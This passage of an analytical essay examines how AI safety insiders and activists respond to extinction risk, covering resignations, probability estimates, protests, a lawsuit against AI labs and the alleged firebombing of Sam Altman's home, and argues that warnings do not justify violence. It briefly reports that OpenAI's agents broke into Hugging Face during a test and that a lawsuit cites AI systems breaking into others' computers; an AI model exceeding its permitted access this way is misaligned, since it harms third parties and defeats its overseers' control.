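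The upper threshold doesn't move because the game assumes that a second builder doesn't increase the danger. If racing makes both players less careful, the case for joining is weaker. Grace also tried a model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. With one set of assumptions, a player did best by putting all its effort into safety even though its rival was racing, because half the benefit of its safety work went to the rival. She warned that such results are sensitive to the assumptions.

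### What people in the industry did in 2026

At the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 tech employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the US government to support a coordinated slowdown in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei repeated the call in September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* (Wright, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported it, but that the Trump administration and the Chinese government dismissed the warnings.

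People who thought the race was unstoppable would have little reason to sign such a letter. But signing requires little sacrifice, and a chief executive can ask for a slowdown and keep racing until one is agreed.

Others have left their jobs, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned on 8 September after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him as saying that people at Anthropic stay because they believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to build AI themselves. He urged researchers not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to put their heads down.

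Coxon did not think catastrophe was inevitable, and wrote that he was optimistic about the potential for coordination. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. He thought this had made agreements between American companies more feasible, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Bilal Chughtai announced on 14 September that he had left Google DeepMind, where he worked on safety. He thought AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent it might be running out. But Wright reports that Chughtai too was optimistic, as long as companies and governments avoided a race. He moved to BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit that trains people to work on making AI beneficial.

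So neither man's departure was resignation in the psychological sense. They stopped working for the companies but didn't stop trying to prevent the catastrophe.

### How likely do they think it is?

Coxon's most quoted claim was that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Irish Times puts his own estimate at only about 10%, and TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) gives that figure as the chance of extinction within ten years if companies don't get the problem under control.

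Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. Hubinger was speaking for himself, though a summary in The Korea Times attributes the estimate to Anthropic. He also wrote that current models pose little risk, and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Some people give higher figures. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *The OpenAI Whistleblower Who Puts The Odds Of Human Extinction At Seventy*, from a personal newsletter by gcoleman86, reports that he gives a 70% chance of catastrophe on the present path. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris as giving "maybe 20%" for a disaster within a year, but that includes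 enslavement and the side effects of major wars as well as death.

| Person | Stated chance of catastrophe | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Close to 100% (2022) | Worked a little less hard, then campaigned for a halt |
| Kokotajlo | 70% on the present path | Left OpenAI and proposed an international slowdown |
| Shlegeris | About 20% within a year, broadly defined | Still a safety researcher |
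| Hubinger | More than 10% within ten years | Stayed at Anthropic |
| Coxon | About 10% within ten years | Left Anthropic and called for a slowdown |
| Chughtai | No figure reported | Left Google DeepMind to work for a training non-profit |

Coxon and Hubinger gave similar odds of doom but made opposite choices. Hubinger thinks Anthropic is trying its best. Coxon thinks Anthropic's efforts are genuine, but that no company can responsibly build an AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. They disagree about where a worried person can do the most good, which those odds don't measure.

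Kokotajlo, for example, expects catastrophe but still works to prevent it. His group proposes that the United States and China agree by 2029 to make their AI development fully transparent, and delay superintelligence until 2040. gcoleman86 writes that Kokotajlo treats this as a wish list, not a forecast. According to Wennerberg, the group also describes a future in which people never build superintelligence, but doesn't favour it, apparently because it seems unrealistic. However, both plans need rival powers to cooperate on an enormous scale, so one doesn't seem much more realistic than the other.

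Critics doubt that these percentages mean much. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects that people in the industry put numbers on events they have no framework for predicting. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, disputes Coxon's timing, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at the two companies think. The percentages are therefore better evidence of how insiders talk than of the size of the risk.

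Warnings of doom from people who work on AI may not be sincere. The columnist in The Irish Times argues that talk of apocalypse helps the industry attract investment, because a product powerful enough to end humanity also sounds enormously profitable. That explains a chief executive's warnings better than someone's decision to leave a well-paid job. Kokotajlo, for example, was probably sincere, since gcoleman86 reports that he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement that would have stopped him criticising OpenAI.

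Wennerberg finds the researchers' calm hard to understand, because he would be frantic if he thought there was a 10–50% chance of extinction next year. But their calm is weak evidence that they are insincere or have given up, since surgeons also learn to stay calm when someone may die.

### The people who are missing

No published survey seems to have linked safety researchers' p(doom) to burnout, saving money, job choice or leaving the field. The evidence consists of essays, comments and interviews, which show that a reaction is possible but not how common it is. Almost all of it comes from people who stayed in the field or left it publicly.

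International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes another team leader at Anthropic as writing that more senior employees are generally more concerned. People may become more worried as they learn more. But senior employees are the ones who stayed, so this comparison, like de Moor's interviews with climate activists, misses any worried people who gave up.

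International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon at first decided only to leave. If he had done so quietly, the public might never have learned that he left out of fear of extinction.

Fatalism may keep many other people from entering AI safety at all. People mostly choose safety work because they think the risk is serious and that effort can reduce it, so those who think effort is useless have little reason to apply. A survey that covers only people already in the field could therefore find that the most pessimistic work as hard as anyone, even if fatalism had kept thousands of capable people out.

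A training organisation such as BlueDot could help to fill this gap by asking all its applicants for both $p_0$ and $p_1$, then following up with them two years later, wherever they were working. If fatalism drives people away, applicants who saw little difference between the two probabilities should be less likely to be working on safety than applicants with the same p(doom) who saw a large difference. The researchers would need to measure exhaustion several times during those two years, because people who burn out may come to think everything is hopeless.

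## Has fear of AI extinction led to radical protest or violence?

Fear of extinction by AI has led mostly to lawful campaigning, sometimes to blockades and hunger strikes, and in one case, allegedly, to attempted murder. The main protest groups all demand something they think would make catastrophe less likely, so none of them seems to be acting on a belief that it is inevitable.

| Who | What they did | What they demand |
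|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Petitions, demonstrations, meetings with politicians | An international pause on the most advanced AI |
| Stop AI | Blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices | A permanent ban on AI smarter than people |
| Three hunger strikers, September 2025 | Stopped eating outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Anthropic should stop, and DeepMind should stop if its rivals do |
| Four nonprofits, November 2026 | Sued five AI companies | A court order freezing AI at its present capabilities |

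PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told CNN, in a report carried by KRDO, that it exists to give people "a peaceful, democratic path" to act on their concerns. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* calls for coordination "grounded in solutions not despair". PauseAI is in effect telling people that a serious lawful effort would make catastrophe much less likely. Its members may not all believe this, since a campaign has good reason to sound hopeful whatever its members think in private. De Moor found that climate groups kept their doubts out of planning meetings.

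Stop AI breaks the law but says it rejects violence. Its members have repeatedly blocked OpenAI's doors in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of them. In November 2025 the public defender's office representing them had a subpoena served on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on stage at a public event. The group hoped their trial would put the threat of extinction before a jury, which activists would have little reason to want if they thought nothing could help.

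Stop AI has had trouble getting everyone to follow its rules. That same month it warned AI companies that one of its co-founders might be a danger to himself or others, but said it knew of no specific threat. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. According to KRDO, Stop AI later said that it had removed its co-founders for "provocative statements" and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

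Some protesters have used hunger strikes instead. Guido Reichstadter went without food outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco for about a month. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted for shorter periods outside Google DeepMind in London. They asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing more advanced models if its rivals also stopped. The demand was shrewd because a public promise to stop together might change the expectations that keep the race going in Grace's game. A year later Hassabis supported a coordinated slowdown, though probably more because of the AI security incidents of summer 2026 than because of the hunger strike.

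Hunger strikers also bear the risk themselves. That makes their protest much easier to defend than sabotage, even if it achieves nothing.

### Asking a court to stop the race

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups want an immediate order forbidding the companies to develop or deploy any system more capable than their best current one, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

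The nonprofits are suing under California's unfair competition law. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, breaching the state's policy on safe AI development, and failing to prevent their systems from breaking into other people's computers. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* explains that the nonprofits cite past incidents as well as future dangers. This should help their case, since a judge can assess a past break-in more easily than a possible future extinction.

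Much of the complaint's evidence about extinction comes from the companies' own leaders, including Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. Common Dreams quotes the complaint's objection that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". The lawsuit therefore challenges the idea that the technology is inevitable. Someone who thinks another company or country will build it anyway would expect little from an order that binds only five American companies, unless the order delayed the technology or led to a wider agreement.

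The coalition also doesn't depend on fear of extinction alone. Heat Initiative campaigns to protect children online, and its chief executive, Brooke Istook, linked the case to chatbots that have encouraged suicide. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about children did much better than messages about extinction.

Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. Hindustan Times also reports that Florida's attorney general asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the judge had not yet ruled. Either case may fail, but both make it harder to claim that people have exhausted every lawful means.

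### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The FBI alleges in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's San Francisco property before dawn on 10 April 2026, setting fire to a gate. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and told security staff that he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt.

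Federal prosecutors charged him with trying to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal term that includes firebombs. State prosecutors added charges of attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. The state charges carry 19 years to life, according to AP's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May.

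News reports differed on whether prosecutors had called the attack terrorism. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the US attorney said he would treat it as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that the accused meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported that the US attorney was already treating it as domestic terrorism. The condition matters because nobody has yet proved the accused's motive.

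The defence says Moreno-Gama was having an acute mental health crisis. His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters that he has a history of autism and mental illness, and called the case "a property crime at best". His parents said they had been trying to get him treatment. The San Francisco district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that the evidence shows he intended to kill. In AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026), Ward says Moreno-Gama had publicly supported peaceful ways of dealing with the danger from AI.

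At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, meaning treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the defence was not seeking diversion for the time being, and that his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. News outlets don't seem to have reported a verdict or plea deal since, and the law presumes him innocent.

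It is also unclear whether the attacker acted alone. Police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout, but the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

Barr (2026) reports in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's* that gunfire hit Altman's home within days of the firebomb. Without evidence of a motive, it would be a mistake to count the gunfire as a second attack by someone who feared AI.

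### Certain of doom, or hoping to prevent it?

In some of the writings that police and journalists attribute to Moreno-Gama, doom sounds certain. Villalobos says officers found him carrying a document with a section about "our impending extinction". The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quotes "A Eulogy for Man", an essay he apparently published early that year. The title presents the essay as a funeral speech for humanity. According to the essay, a few men at the top have already chosen to build AI on everyone else's behalf.

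But the essay then asks whether people should let this happen, and ends with "We are worth fighting for". In December 2025 he had allegedly written on PauseAI's forum, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Someone who thought it was already too late would be unlikely to write this. The first part of the document is headed "Your Last Warning", and the last part is a letter telling Altman to redeem himself if he survives. Warnings and calls to repent make sense only if the people who receive them can still change what happens.

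The published extracts are more consistent with an urgent belief that catastrophe could still be averted than with certainty of doom. If their author thought about the odds at all, his view was closer to Malm's case for sabotage than to fatalism, although Malm opposes hurting people.

The author may also have cared little about results. The essay expresses admiration for people who die or kill for their ideas, and the document says that he must "lead by example" to show he is sincere. Someone with that motive might act even with little chance of success. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, as his lawyer says, he may have had no consistent strategy, because people in a psychotic state often build delusions from what they have been reading.

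The extracts are a biased sample too. Villalobos quoted only what she needed to justify an arrest, and journalists tend to pick the most alarming lines. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* describes the suspect's tone as hardening over time. This is plausible, but a reporter who already knows the outcome can find that pattern in almost anyone's angry posts.

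Altman first connected the attack with a critical magazine profile of him. Within four days, people had blamed the profile, AI safety groups and mental illness. Any or all of these could have contributed.

If the allegations are true, the case shows that a person who fears extinction by AI can turn to violence, but not how often this happens or whether the fear caused the violence. A young man in a severe mental crisis who had never heard of AI risk might have hurt nobody, or might have chosen another target.

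### What the protest groups knew

PauseAI (2026) says that the suspect joined its public forum about two years before the attack, posted 34 messages and had no role in the organisation. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. Fortune (2026) links him to the remark about midnight, and The Decoder reports that this remark drew the warning. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages as part of a routine ban, but stopped when they realised investigators might need them.

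He also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. According to KRDO, the group says he stopped posting when someone told him it would.

Any organisation would condemn an attack like this, so the groups' earlier actions are better evidence of their attitude to violence. PauseAI's moderators warned him four months before the attack, and Stop AI enforced a rule against talk of violence. Stop AI had also warned AI companies about its own co-founder, which did some damage to its reputation. These actions suggest that neither group privately welcomes violence.

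But banning talk of violence doesn't change anyone's mind. It may keep a forum peaceful while driving away someone whom other members might have talked out of violence. Moderators face a hard choice, because letting that person keep posting could encourage someone else.

PauseAI argues that people with serious concerns are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to express them. This is plausible, but the case provides little support for it, because the suspect had access to a peaceful group for two years and posted in its forum about once every three weeks. He may have needed a closer connection than an online forum can offer, or no campaign may have been enough to satisfy him.

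### Do extinction warnings justify violence?

After the attack, some Silicon Valley figures accused AI critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). People who make this accusation sometimes argue that extinction claims logically justify violence, because if a company is about to kill eight billion people, killing its chief executive to prevent this would seem to be self-defence. By this argument, anyone who says AI will kill everyone but rejects violence is either insincere or inconsistent.

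The conclusion doesn't follow. Most people think defensive violence is justified only if it is necessary, has a decent chance of working, and is proportionate to the threat. A huge threat helps to meet only the last condition. Killing one executive wouldn't stop OpenAI, which has other managers and plenty of investors, and it wouldn't stop OpenAI's rivals. The earlier objections to gambling also apply.

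By the same argument, many ordinary warnings would also be wrong. Doctors who point out that tobacco kills more than seven million people a year aren't saying it is acceptable to attack tobacco executives.

The critics have a better point about force by governments. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that countries enforcing a ban on large AI training runs should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He meant states acting under an international agreement, not individuals. Governments back many laws with the threat of force, so this is less extraordinary than it sounds. But a reader who accepts the need for force and thinks governments will never use it could decide to act alone. Yudkowsky's main answer is that private violence wouldn't save anyone, but a desperate reader may think their own case is an exception.

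PauseAI holds that violence would work against its aims and is also "morally wrong". The moral claim makes its position more robust, because someone who accepts it has a reason to refrain even from an attack they expect to succeed.

### Do they make people more tolerant of violence?

Warnings about AI might still raise tolerance for violence, because people can become violent without reasoning validly. There is almost no direct evidence on whether they do. The published results of the experiments on AI warnings don't cover what people think of attacking executives.

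Research on other conflicts suggests that how people describe their opponents may matter more than how likely they say disaster is. Tausch and colleagues found that contempt predicted support for violence more consistently than a lack of hope did. "AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone" is frightening but expresses no contempt for anyone. Stop AI has described OpenAI's work as the attempted murder of everyone on earth, which comes much closer to inviting violent self-defence. The essay attributed to Moreno-Gama, which blames "a few insecure men at the top", is also contemptuous. Campaigners could drop such language without hiding their beliefs about the risk.

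The small number of attackers is the best evidence that expecting AI to cause extinction rarely makes people violent on its own. Nobody has counted the people who expect this, but if only one in 20 American adults thinks it will probably happen, that is about 13 million people. If prosecutors are right about Moreno-Gama's motive, he is one of very few of them who have attacked anyone because of that belief.

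This doesn't fully answer the critics. People who don't fear AI have little reason to attack the head of an AI company, so fear of AI might multiply the risk of such an attack many times and still leave it tiny. The fear might also change only whom a violent person attacks. If that person would otherwise have attacked a politician, a warning about AI has put Altman in more danger without making society more violent.

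The American dispute over abortion is a useful comparison, because many opponents believe doctors kill hundreds of thousands of children a year. Tens of millions of Americans think abortion is morally wrong, and nearly all of them have been peaceful. But since 1993, anti-abortion extremists have murdered at least 11 people, and others have burned or bombed clinics. If fear of AI follows the same pattern, most people who hold it will never hurt anyone, but AI companies will need to protect their staff for decades.

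Researchers could test tolerance of violence directly with an experiment. Some participants would read a warning of extinction, others would read the same warning with an attack on the executives' characters, and the rest would read something unrelated. Researchers would then ask them all whether violence against AI companies is ever justified. If only the personal attack raised approval, campaigners would know to avoid such attacks. The experiment wouldn't show who might commit a crime.

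### Should people withhold a true warning?

The claim that violence defeats the aims of AI safety groups is plausible, but the effect is hard to measure. Fortune reports that Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organisation, was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. When she landed, journalists wanted to talk about the firebomb. The attack also gave Altman a sympathetic audience. A small movement that the public barely knows may not benefit from any radical flank effect.

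The attack hasn't destroyed the movement, though. Within seven months, tech employees had published their call for a coordinated slowdown and four nonprofits had gone to court. Both might have happened sooner or attracted more support without the attack, but nobody can tell.

Critics who want AI safety groups to stop talking about extinction also have to explain what company leaders should do. According to Hindustan Times, the lawsuit quotes these leaders' warnings about the destruction of civilisation. After the attack, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", though he asked people to calm their rhetoric. If safety groups kept quiet but company leaders did not, the public would hear about the danger mainly from people who profit from the technology.

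The case for speaking out is strong if the warnings are true and people act on them. Suppose the warnings provoke one extra murder a year for ten years, but lower the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, they would lead to ten deaths but save 800,000 lives in expectation. Killing someone is morally different from telling the truth to millions of people, one of whom then chooses to kill, though a violent person might use similar arithmetic to defend an assassination.

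This calculation is weak because it assumes that warnings lower the risk, and there is little evidence that they raise support for safety measures. People who issue such warnings have a stronger case if they also appeal to honesty, since the public has a claim to know about a serious danger whether or not telling them changes policy.
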